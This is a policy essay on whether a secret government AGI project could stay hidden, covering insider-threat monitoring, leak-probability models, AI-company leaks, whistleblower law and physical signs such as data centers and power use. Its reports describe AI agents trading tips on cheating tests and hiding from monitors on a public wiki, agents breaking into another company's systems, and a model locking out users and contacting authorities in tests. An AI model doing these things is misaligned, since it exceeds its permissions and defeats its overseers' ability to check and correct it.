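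Activity monitoring software records what employees open, copy, print or send on a work network and flags anything unusual. Analysts can compare those records with personnel files and reports from colleagues. In the Pentagon, such reports go to a central office, which has 13 criteria for what staff must report. According to the DoD Inspector General, the criteria cover violence, terrorism and "questionable allegiance to the United States" as well as unauthorized disclosures. A system this broad may catch someone planning an attack, but it may also make employees afraid to criticize a program in front of colleagues.

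The government used to reinvestigate people with clearances only every several years. Under continuous vetting, computers check criminal, financial and other records for as long as a person holds a clearance.

### What auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined six parts of the Defense Department in *Insider Threats* (GAO, 2015). All six had begun to apply the minimum standards, but only three had worked out a baseline of normal activity, which analysts need to recognize abnormal activity. The same year, the department's Inspector General found that the military services did not yet fully comply because they lacked guidance and steady funding. In July 2019, the department finished the plan GAO had wanted.

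The Energy Department did worse, although it looks after the country's nuclear weapons designs. Its national laboratories would also be an obvious place for a classified AGI project. In *Nuclear Security* (2023), GAO reported that the department had not put seven required measures in place more than eight years after starting its insider threat program, despite nearly 50 findings and recommendations from independent reviewers. Defense One (2023) reported that the monitoring of activity on all the department's classified networks was a continuing concern. Two offices that reported separately to the secretary shared the work, and the budget had no dedicated money for the contractors who run the nuclear sites. A new order in December 2024 fixed much of this, but two of GAO's seven recommendations remained open in spring 2026.

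These audits checked whether agencies had built what the rules require, not how many leaks the programs had prevented, which would be very hard to measure. The evidence is better that the records help investigators after a leak. For example, logs showed that only six people had printed the report Reality Winner leaked.

### The warnings about Jack Teixeira

Teixeira, who was later sentenced to 15 years in prison, was a junior computer specialist at an Air National Guard base on Cape Cod. He needed access to a top-secret network to maintain it, but did not need to read the intelligence on it. The FBI believes he began posting secrets online in February 2022. *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (Air Force Inspector General, 2023) describes four occasions when his unit noticed something wrong.

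In July or August 2022 someone saw him looking at intelligence reports and told his supervisor, but nobody wrote it down. In September a colleague saw him copying from intelligence reports onto a sticky note. His superiors told him to shred the note and never checked whether he had. At a briefing in October he asked and answered questions using what seemed to be secret information, and his superiors ordered him to stop his research. In January 2023 a colleague caught him reading intelligence again. This time the squadron told security officials, but played down the problem and did not give them its written records. The FBI arrested him in April.

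The inspector general concluded that three people deliberately failed to report Teixeira fully, though they knew they should. Unit members feared that security officials might "overreact". A proper report could have ended the disclosures several months earlier. The unit also encouraged its technicians to attend weekly intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered, which blurred the rule that people should see only what their jobs require. Teixeira's background check had turned up negative information, but the agency that cleared him did not pass it on to his unit. The Guard disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023).

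Teixeira's colleagues had already spotted him without more software, though it might have helped. They kept quiet because, like many employees who avoid whistleblower channels, they did not trust the people who received reports to respond sensibly. A small, compartmented project would not give a technician such wide access, but it would still depend on coworkers to report one another, and members of a close-knit team might be even more reluctant to do so.

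### Polygraphs and AI since 2025

A polygraph records signs such as heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner asks questions. In April 2025 the FBI confirmed that it was using polygraphs to find employees who might have talked to the press. The Defense and Homeland Security departments were also using them to look for leakers, according to Michigan Public's *The FBI and other agencies are using polygraphs to find leakers* (2025). That fall, according to ClearanceJobs (2025), leaked memos described a Pentagon plan for wider testing, partly to protect information that was sensitive but not necessarily classified.

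In August 2026 investigators gave polygraph tests to roughly 50 members of the Joint Staff, who work for the country's top military officers, according to a *New York Times* report that Loving (2026) summarized in *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests*. The investigators were looking for the sources of stories about the Iran war, including the munitions shortage it had caused. CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* reported that several dozen people had taken tests that summer, including senior commanders. Two officials, speaking anonymously about the leak investigation, told CBS that nobody had failed the questions about leaking.

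The polygraph results would have proved little either way. A commentary in Defense One (2025) cites reviews by the National Academy of Sciences and the American Psychological Association to argue that polygraphs have a weak scientific basis. No bodily reaction is specific to lying, and an honest person may sweat from fear or anger. If one of 50 people has leaked and the test wrongly flags one honest person in ten, it will flag about five honest people and at most one leaker. The tests may still prevent some leaks, because an official who expects to be tested may not return a reporter's call.

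AI is changing vetting. An official at the agency that runs most background checks said it was trying to have AI make very small decisions and pass the results to a person, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*. Insider threat offices collect more records than their analysts can read, and a language model could look through all of them. But very few employees leak, so even an accurate system would mostly flag innocent people, and someone would have to investigate them.

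Private AI companies face the same pressure to watch their staff. In October 2026 an OpenAI engineer was under arrest, accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. He has pleaded not guilty. Researchers said the case showed that AI companies needed tighter control over employees' access to sensitive information (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026, *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*).

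### A formula for leaks

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, proposed a way to estimate how long a large group can keep a secret. He wanted to show that supposed conspiracies, such as NASA faking the moon landings, would have involved too many people to stay secret.

His model gives everyone who knows the secret the same small chance, *p*, of exposing it in a given year, whether deliberately or by accident. One exposure is enough to end the secret. If *N* people keep it for *t* years, the expected number of exposures is *pNt*. In a slightly simplified form, the probability of at least one is:

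P = 1 − exp(−pNt)

The term exp(−pNt) is the probability that nobody exposes the secret. Grimes's published formula replaces *pN* with 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, the chance that at least one person talks in a year. The two formulas nearly agree for small groups, but Grimes's gives lower risks for very large ones.

He estimated *p* from three secrets that came out. In one, the Tuskegee study, the Public Health Service withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis. In another, the FBI ignored a scientist's warnings about unreliable tests in its own forensics laboratory.

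| Secret | People counted | Years to exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA internet surveillance (PRISM) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee syphilis study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes inferred these rates rather than observing them directly. He assumed that each secret had a 50 percent chance of being exposed by the time it actually was, and solved for *p*. He then used the lowest rate, about four per million, to give the conspirators the best odds of keeping their secret.

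At that rate, a secret known to 30,000 people for five years has an expected 0.6 exposures and about a 45 percent chance of at least one. (The published formula gives 44 percent.) A secret known to 1,000 people for two years has about a 0.8 percent chance of exposure.

The original paper contained a mathematical error, which does not affect these figures. For groups that shrink as members die, the calculated chance that a secret had come out rose and then fell, although an exposed secret cannot become secret again. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment by nmrqip (2016) on the journal's website, compared this to dead patients coming back to life. Within weeks, Grimes (2016) published a *Correction* that added up the risk over time. Results for groups of constant size did not change. He later used the corrected version in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature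 of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*.

### Why the estimate is so uncertain

The value of *p* is a much bigger problem than the error. Another commenter, Martin Robbins, objected that three cases couldn't give a general rate when one had a rate more than 50 times the others. The journal's editor replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest. That is a fair defense of an argument against the moon-landing hoax theory, since a higher rate would only strengthen that argument, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a real project will leak. At the FBI rate, the chance that 1,000 people expose a secret within two years is about 39 percent, compared with 0.8 percent at the rate Grimes used.

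The rate is also low because Grimes counted the NSA's entire staff of 30,000, though he acknowledged that far fewer would have known about PRISM. If only 1,000 of them did, the rate per informed person would be 30 times as high, and 1,000 fully informed people would have about a 22 percent chance of exposing a secret within two years. The 0.8 percent figure therefore applies to 1,000 employees, most of whom know little or nothing about the secret.

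The rate could also be too high, because Grimes studied only secrets that came out, and nobody can count the ones that stayed secret. He thought his cautious assumptions more than made up for this, but he had no way to check.

The Army counted 1,500 leaks from the Manhattan Project. Over two years, with a workforce of about 125,000, that is about 6,000 per million people per year, or 1,500 times Grimes's figure. But the Army was counting careless talk, while Grimes counted disclosures that ended a secret. The project had none of those before Hiroshima, although Grimes's lowest rate implies that a group of 125,000 people would have about a 78 percent chance of at least one such disclosure within three years.

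The model failed there partly because it assumes that everyone involved has the same knowledge and motives. Most workers at Oak Ridge did not know what they were making, and most of those who did know wanted the project to succeed. Thomas Tamm, by contrast, understood the wiretapping program well enough to think it illegal. A hundred people who know enough about a program to object to it are a greater risk to its secrecy than thousands of technicians who have no objection.

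The model also treats leaks as independent, but one can lead to another. Mark Klein came forward with his AT&T diagrams after reading about the wiretapping in the *Times*. An alarming event inside a program can also upset many people at once. If leaks cluster in these ways, some programs will have several and others none, so the chance of no leak at all is higher than the formula gives for the same average number of leaks.

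Finally, one leak is often not enough to check a secret program. The *Times* held the wiretapping story for more than a year, and the 2006 report on phone records changed little until Snowden leaked a court order. Grimes's formula is still useful for comparing projects because it shows how the risk of a leak grows with time and the number of people involved, but its percentages are not forecasts.

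### If AI does most of the research

A classified AGI project that relied on AI for most of its research would need fewer scientists and engineers, and might finish sooner. Those who remained might also know less, because a researcher who supervises hundreds of AI agents may see only their summaries, not the failures and odd results she would see if she ran the experiments herself. If a safety test went badly, perhaps no human outside the leadership would read the full results.

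Automation would also make the threat of resignation a weaker restraint on secret programs. In 2004 President Bush changed the wiretapping program because senior officials were ready to resign. Managers have less reason to fear resignations if AI can do the work of the people who leave.

On the other hand, each remaining insider would matter more. One of 20 people who oversee a project can probably describe much more of it than one of 2,000 who each built a small part, and a reporter would have more reason to believe her. Losing her could also delay the work if no one else understood some part of it. But she would know that investigators would have only 20 suspects.

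Even if a project automated its research, people outside the research staff would still know something about it. Companies would have to build data centers and supply them with chips and electricity, and officials would have to approve the funding. If the government used the finished system, analysts and military officers would see what it can do.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a project has 2,000 researchers, who leak at the FBI rate of 245 per million a year, and 20,000 builders, users and officials, who leak at Grimes's lowest rate of about four per million a year. The chance of a leak over two years is about 68 percent. If AI replaces all but 200 of the researchers, the chance falls to 23 percent, and most of the remaining risk comes from the builders, users and officials. With no researchers at all, it would still be 15 percent.

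But a leak from the outer circle would be less informative. A builder could reveal that the project existed and roughly how big it was, and a user could describe what the system did. Neither would likely know that the project's managers had hidden a failed test or trained the system to serve one faction in the government. With automation, the public could therefore be fairly likely to hear about a project but unlikely to learn of serious wrongdoing inside it.

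### AI models that report wrongdoing

AI systems that replaced human researchers would know what those researchers would have known, and some models have tried to report misconduct in tests. In May 2025 Anthropic described experiments in which its model Claude Opus 4 had email and other tools, was told to act boldly, and saw evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users. It often locked the users out of computer systems or sent evidence to the media and law enforcement. In one scenario it wrote to federal regulators about a fictional drug company that planned to falsify safety data.

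In later tests, this behavior depended heavily on the setting. In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025), Agrawal and colleagues put models from several companies into staged cases of misconduct. Rates of reporting varied widely between model families. Models reported more often when told to act morally, and less often when given a more complex task, or more tools and a detailed procedure to follow. Because the evidence was invented, the results are weak evidence of how often a model would report real misconduct at work.

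Supporters of letting AI models report grave crimes argue that a government which replaces its staff with obedient machines also loses the people who might have objected. A model that reported such crimes could restore some of that restraint, and officials could not frighten it with prison. Opponents point out that a model usually has only part of the relevant information and may mistake a test, a joke or planted evidence for a crime. Millions of people use the same model, so even a small error rate could produce many false accusations. Opponents also object that a model that secretly acts against its operators when it thinks they are wrong is dangerous if its judgment is bad.

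In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic accepted that a model might in principle be right to report severe misconduct to outsiders after trying everything else. But the company wanted Claude to rule this out for now, because Claude's judgment was not good enough and society had no arrangements for handling such reports. Claude may still refuse to take part in something it considers wrong.

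In a classified project, a model would probably run on a network with no outside connection, so it could not email a reporter. The government could instead let it send reports to an inspector general or the intelligence committees, who could investigate before anyone acted on its claims. That would avoid many of the objections to a leak. But the project's managers would control the model's training and its connections, and if they were breaking the law, they could train it not to report them or cut off the channel. An inspector would need independent access to the model to find out whether they had done either.

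## What reporters learn about AI companies, and what classification would change

AI companies already do the research that a classified AGI project would do, and reporters learn a good deal about them. Since 2018, insiders have helped expose a military contract, exit agreements that silenced former staff, AI agents that took over a website, and a secret request from the NSA. As far as the public knows, prosecutors have charged none of these sources. Most of what they revealed was unclassified company information, so they mainly risked their jobs and stock.

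### Google and Project Maven

The Defense Department started Project Maven in 2017 to use AI to find objects in drone video. The project was public, but Google's role was not. Google won its contract that September, employees began arguing about it on internal mailing lists, and Gizmodo reported the company's involvement in March 2018. By April more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter asking the chief executive to cancel the work. About a dozen employees later resigned. The head of Google's cloud business had told staff the contract was worth $9 million, but leaked emails showed that her sales team hoped it would grow to $250 million a year.

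In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. Gizmodo's sources stayed anonymous. The people who objected had succeeded quickly and with little sacrifice, but the Pentagon continued the work with other contractors, and in February 2025 Google dropped its promise about weapons. The protest depended on thousands of employees being able to read about the contract and discuss it at work.

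### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, and not to reveal that they had made the promise. People who refused could lose stock they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, had refused even though he thought he was giving up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had not known about the threat to people's stock. Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and that Altman had signed 13 months earlier. Within a week of the first story, OpenAI released most former employees from the promise and said it would not take anyone's stock.

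In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements to stay silent about risks, to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent body, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish employees who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

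Companies have been reluctant to agree to that last request. In April 2024 OpenAI had fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner for allegedly leaking information. He says he shared a brainstorming document about safety with three outside researchers. He also believes the company resented a memo he sent the board about weak security. OpenAI denies that it fired him over the memo.

### The wiki incident

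On May 24, 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI began posting on DseWiki, a little-used German website for programmers, according to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison. A human moderator cleaned up on June 2. Two weeks later the agents made about 13,000 edits in one week. Because the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, the agents made backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ". The activity stopped on June 22, apart from a short burst in early July.

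The agents were swapping tips on how to cheat on tests OpenAI had set them and how to hide their behavior from human monitors. Two outside researchers discovered this in late August while searching the open web for signs of unauthorized agents. *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026) reported that nobody had tipped them off. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) made the discovery public on September 4, almost 15 weeks after the first posts. It relied on the new research and on two people familiar with the matter.

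The wiki was open to anyone, so insiders mattered mostly for showing that OpenAI already knew about its agents' activity there. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone but didn't address the claim about executives. The researchers also found that the activity had stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses linked to OpenAI.

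OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the story appeared. It compared the incident to problems it had already disclosed and promised a framework for reporting such incidents. Nolan notes that no American law required OpenAI to tell anyone. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents within 15 days. The European Commission said it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when.

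Congress had learned less by asking. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar asked whether there had been similar cases, and Ryan said OpenAI refused to answer. He promised hearings if Democrats won the House, which they did in November. OpenAI also brought in three outside researchers to examine the breach, but it restricted them to roughly the week it happened and gave them only a few days in its offices. A review that limited was unlikely to find the wiki.

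### The NSA's request

On November 30, 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that the instruction came from Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Bans Crypto-Breaking Math Research, Warning a Breakthrough Could 'Melt the Internet'*, The Information's reporters had seen Chen's internal message, which warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet" and told staff to keep any such work need-to-know.

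The government's role emerged three days later. The *New York Times*, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause the research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. Faisal (2026) noted in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed the request. A Reuters story in *The Jerusalem Post* then added that Google had all but stopped its cryptography research in November and that Anthropic had paused its own in October. The talks with the government had begun in the summer, so they stayed secret for about four months.

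In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said they had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when", and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They did not mention a request to pause.

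The leaks may not have changed much. The NSA publicly urged everyone to move to newer encryption on December 2, two days after the first story, but VandeHei attributes the timing to the agency's alarm at the findings. The warning gave the public most of what it needed to protect itself, and the companies had good reason to withhold the details, which could help attackers.

VandeHei also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime" and said it was unclear why officials kept it hidden. He did not name the models or the legal authority for rejecting them. His account is friendly to the government, and officials may have authorized some of the disclosures, which would make it partly a plant. Either way, Americans learned from a news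 site that their government has been secretly deciding which AI models companies may release.

### What protects company staff now

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main law written for these employees. It bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing an employee who reports a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and update the employee on the progress of the report.

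The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out contractors and most engineers. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so agents cheating on tests through a German wiki would probably not qualify. The law also does not protect anyone for talking to a reporter, so the employees who spoke to Reuters probably had no claim under it.

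Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect more people, including contractors, and would cover reports to Congress and federal regulators about security flaws and serious dangers, even if no law had been broken. Employees who suffered reprisals could get their jobs back with double back pay, and no exit agreement could waive these rights. The bill has not become law, and it also does not cover disclosures to the press.

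Company policies fill some of the gap. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, and Anthropic promised that year not to use exit agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. But a company can rewrite its own policy and usually decides whether an employee has broken it.

### Adding secrecy one step at a time

One possibility is that a company's researchers receive clearances but keep building commercial models. The executive order on classification covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produced for it. A failed safety test on a commercial model would remain company information, and an employee who leaked it would still risk her job rather than prison. She would risk prosecution under the Espionage Act if she passed on information the government had shared, such as intelligence about Chinese AI companies.

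She would still have more to lose. If her job required a clearance, officials could end her career by revoking it, and SB 53 gives her no way to get it back. She might also stop talking about anything close to classified work because she could not be sure which facts were secret. Foreign citizens generally can't get clearances, so some of her colleagues would lose access to the work. The rules the NSA is considering would go further than this example by requiring a clearance to do certain research at all. The government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science.

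If the government paid for the research and put it in a compartment, the results would be classified from the start, and giving them to a reporter could bring ten years in prison on each count. SB 53 would be nearly useless to an employee. A state attorney general would normally have no access to the compartment, so giving one the details could be a crime. The statute also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". The employee would be left with the federal protections for contractors' staff who use an authorized channel.

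The compartment would also prevent a protest like the one at Google, since most employees would not know about the work. Even the company's directors might not know, and its investors would know even less. Federal rules let a company with classified contracts formally exclude uncleared directors from access to classified information.

If the project's existence is secret too, an employee can't safely tell a friend, or a lawyer without access, what her complaint is about. Going to Congress is also harder, because the Secretary of Defense may limit reports on the most sensitive defense programs to the chairman and senior minority member of each defense committee. Unless she knows who has been told, she can't be sure which legislators are entitled to hear her complaint.

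Some people could still talk. Employees who left before the work became secret could lawfully point out that their old colleagues had stopped publishing, but those who left later would be bound to secrecy for life. Investors might notice revenue with no visible customer, and suppliers would know what they had delivered, though both usually sign confidentiality agreements.

Members of Congress have the strongest legal position. The Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say in legislative business, and in 1971 Senator Mike Gravel relied on that protection to read from the Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee meeting. But a member who did this could lose a committee seat and all further access to secrets. Senators Wyden and Udall knew about the phone records program but only hinted at it. A foreign government might learn of the project through spies, as Stalin learned of the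 atomic bomb, and have no reason to reveal it. If a rival did announce it, many Americans would suspect propaganda.

### Three ways to organize the work

The government could buy classified services from a company that otherwise stayed commercial. It could form a partnership, in which a company's staff did the research while the government supplied money, security and some managers. Or it could run the project itself. The press would probably learn that the project existed in all three cases, but its chances of learning about a hidden failure would vary greatly among them.

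A rough estimate needs a leak rate. Suppose 1,000 people at the AI companies knew of the cryptography talks, which stayed out of the press for four months. Grimes's method then gives about 2,100 leaks per million people per year, more than eight times the rate he inferred for the FBI's forensics laboratory. The 1,000 is a guess, and the result is at least as uncertain as his. But the two rates give a range, with government employees at the low end and AI company staff at the high end. The table applies both rates, over a two-year period, to a failed safety test that managers have hidden.

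| Arrangement | People who know of the test (assumed) | Chance of a leak, FBI rate to AI company rate | Project's existence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company with classified contracts | 1,000 | 39% to 98% | Almost certain to come out |
| Public-private partnership | 200 | 9% to 56% | Likely to come out |
| Fully state-run project | 50 | 2% to 19% | Somewhat more likely than not to come out |

For a company with classified contracts, the true figure is probably near the top of the range, because the government would be using much the same models as everyone else and most of the people who tested them would have no clearance. Maven suggests that the contract would become public within months, but how the government used the models could stay secret much longer.

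A partnership is harder to judge. It would employ people used to arguing about their work in public, and the company would still have investors and ordinary customers. But its leaders might side with the government against a source. According to The Jerusalem Post, Altman said on a podcast that officials were right to decide "who sees what when" in code-breaking research. An estimate in the middle of the range, perhaps one chance in three, seems reasonable.

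In a state-run project, the figure would be near the bottom because managers could choose and monitor all the staff. The estimate for the project's existence is based on the leading AI researchers being so well known that reporters would notice if many of them left their companies at once.

A state-run project would depend heavily on its own channels for complaints, because leaks about its inner workings would be so rare. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes several such channels, based partly on interviews with experts. Technical staff would have a formal way to dissent, and could stay anonymous by having someone else speak for them. The project would have to resolve each complaint, not just record it. Urgent warnings would travel on a system modeled on one that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, that system cut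 the time for critical news to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under an hour.

Hastings-Woodhouse would also make it easier to qualify for legal protection. A contractor's employee who reports a danger must currently show that it is "substantial and specific", which is hard when a model might be deceiving its testers. She would protect anyone who reasonably believed that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

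These ideas are sensible and would help an employee whose managers had missed a danger, but they would help much less if the managers were hiding it. In her design, reports of dangerous capabilities go to the project's board, internal auditors and risk monitoring team, and to selected executive branch officials. Congress would give the board its authority but is not among the recipients, so an employee who distrusted all of the recipients would still have to find a legislator with access to the compartment or break the law.

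## Signs of a secret AGI project that outsiders could see

If nobody inside a state-run AGI project talked, outsiders would have to infer its existence from what it built and bought, or from what its scientists stopped publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own, visited a university library in Voronezh to look for foreign responses to this work. He found none, and saw that the leading American and British nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and that April he wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet program.

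The physicists had stopped publishing to protect the secret, and their silence revealed it. But Flerov could not tell from that silence how far the Americans had got, and he could not rule out that the physicists had all moved to other war work such as radar, as many had. Stalin got the details of the project from spies.

### Prisoner flights and missile silos

In 2002 a plane spotter named Ray and his friends noticed civilian aircraft flying to places such as Afghanistan, Libya and Uzbekistan, according to *The CIA's torture taxi* (2013). They indexed the tail numbers, looked for the owners and found front companies. One plane, N313P, had blanket permission to land at any U.S. Army base in the world.

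Plane spotters' logs helped reporters and human rights groups show how often the CIA was flying terrorism suspects to secret prisons, though the spotters had not set out to expose anything. "It's not the CIA bit that interests us," one told the Mail & Guardian. The Council of Europe then requested official data on 55 suspicious aircraft, and about 20 national aviation authorities supplied some, according to The Rendition Project's *Flight Data*. These records showed where a plane had gone, but investigators needed former prisoners and officials to learn who was aboard and what happened to them.

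In 2021 Decker Eveleth, a young researcher in California, found 120 missile silos under construction near Yumen in China. *Chinese ICBM Silos* (Lewis and Eveleth 2021) explains how he did it. China puts a distinctive shelter over each silo while digging it. Eveleth and his colleague Jeffrey Lewis knew these shelters from a training site where silo parts had been lying outside. The Yumen field covers about 700 square miles and a sharp satellite image only about 30, so Eveleth used images from a company that photographs large areas almost daily at about three meters per pixel. Even so, he and Lewis at first missed the earliest construction, which had begun in March 2020.

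The work needed no security clearance, as Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program* points out. But the images could not show how many of the silos would hold missiles. According to Anchorage Daily News' *China is building more than 100 new missile silos* (2021), Lewis suspects China is building more silos than missiles, and it has used decoys before.

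### Seven signs of an AI project

| Sign | What it could show | Innocent explanations | How a project could hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data center with heavy cooling | A large cluster exists, and its rough size | Very common; companies are building dozens | Use part of a known commercial site |
| Power contracts | Size and timing, sometimes years ahead | Very common; factories sign them too | Generate power on site, or sign through a company |
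| Chip purchases | Someone is gathering computing power | Common; cloud companies buy chips to rent out | Buy through an established customer |
| Hiring and departures | Which skills a project needs | Common for one person, rare for 20 at once | Leave staff on their old payroll |
| Researchers who stop publishing | Someone wants a subject kept quiet | Common; companies guard their methods | Keep publishing lesser work |
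| Budget lines | The government is spending heavily | Fairly common; many secret programs have vague titles | Spread the money, or let a company pay first |
| Delayed model releases | A company is keeping its best model to itself | Very common; testing and cost cause delays | Release weaker models on schedule |

The physical signs are the easiest to study. Epoch AI, a research group, keeps a public database of AI data centers. According to its *Methodology*, analysts look for cooling equipment outside a building, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Backup generators normally need an air quality permit, and the application may include the generators' capacity and even blueprints. Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* describes a Huawei site in China where analysts used colored smears in a satellite image, left by moving fans, as part of their evidence that a building was running.

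On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing power, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. Most of the rest is probably smaller or less reported rather than secret. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are less hopeful than Epoch AI about satellites, which they think are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others. The two disagree less than they seem to, because Epoch AI's analysts usually start from a news story or company announcement, which a secret project would try to avoid.

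### How visible is a frontier cluster?

OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, is one of the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Data centers* puts the electricity demand of its computing equipment at 824 megawatts (MW) and its computing power at about a million H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. Cooling and other overhead typically add 20 to 50 percent, so the whole site needs about 990 to 1,240 MW, around a tenth of New York City's peak demand.

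A campus under construction in the next county is on 1,200 acres (4.9 square kilometers) and has a planned capacity of 2,000 MW, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. At that density, a cluster like Abilene's would take up about two square kilometers, or more than 200,000 pixels in the images Eveleth used. Satellites would almost certainly reveal a new site of this size, and anyone comparing images over several months could see the roofs being built.

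Utility records would probably reveal the site too if it drew power from the grid, because a utility has to plan for that much demand. A site with its own gas plant might hardly appear in those records, but the plant would normally need an air quality permit, and its turbines would be easy to see. Satellite images from May 2026 show gas turbines at the two Colossus sites near Memphis, where the data firm Cleanview counts 1,498 MW of turbine capacity.

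A smaller project would be much harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s. At a tenth of that size, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. The 10 MW figure rests on one study, whose classifier found every site above that size and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if the owners are actively hiding them.

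In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) calculates that training a model with 10^27 operations in two years would take about 20,000 H100s and 32 MW of power. Two proposals for international AI agreements set their ceiling at 10^27 operations. Parshall assumes that an owner hiding the cluster behind another customer's meter would want a host that uses at least five times as much power as the cluster. Only about 50 industrial sites in the United States are big enough, mostly places such as refineries, steel mills and chemical plants, so inspectors could visit them all.

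The owner could instead split the training among many small sites that exchange results periodically. The smallest site Parshall considers has 16 chips and uses about as much electricity as 20 homes. Matching the 20,000-chip cluster would take at least 1,250 such sites. About 943,000 commercial buildings use more power than one of these sites, but few use it steadily day and night. A utility in British Columbia looked for stolen power by comparing what its lines carried with what customers' meters recorded, and cut theft by more than 80 percent. The theft was mainly by cannabis growers whose sites used about as much power as Parshall's smallest.

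These estimates are too optimistic for a reporter investigating an American project. Koopmanschap and Barten note that anyone can use satellites, but power monitoring needs the utility's cooperation. Parshall's method also needs readings from across the grid and probably thousands of inspections a year. In papers on international agreements, a government does this work to catch someone else, but a government running the secret project could choose not to look.

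### Chips, staff and releases

Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder is also traceable, which leaves about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, but a million chips would have about as much computing power as the whole Abilene site. The limit also doesn't apply to a project that uses a known company's chips, because those count as traced.

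The AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios about advanced AI, has estimated how much computing power China could hide if it began diverting chips a year before a deal with the United States to control AI. A competent effort could get between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the Americans unambiguous evidence, according to a passage a reader quotes below the post *Additional research for Plan A*. The post says the team had differing intuitions about secret projects and remains very uncertain.

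The spending would be harder to hide than it was for the atomic bomb. Epoch AI estimates that computing equipment costs $38 billion per gigawatt, so a cluster like Abilene's would cost about $31 billion. But the government could rent computing power from a company that had already bought the equipment, and the spending would then look like an ordinary cloud contract.

Staffing may become a weaker sign as AI does more of the research. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an informal essay, describes a hypothetical company where a few scientists direct thousands of AI workers. The company could move the people the AI replaced to other teams, so outsiders would not see a wave of departures.

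Flerov's method would also work less well on AI companies than on physicists in 1942. Nuclear physicists had been publishing eagerly, so their silence was strange, whereas AI companies already keep many of their methods from competitors. When Anthropic and Google cut back their cryptography research in the fall of 2026, the public learned of it from reporters with sources. A gap of a month or two is too short to notice in the journals. A stronger sign would be if well-known researchers at several companies went quiet at once and stayed quiet.

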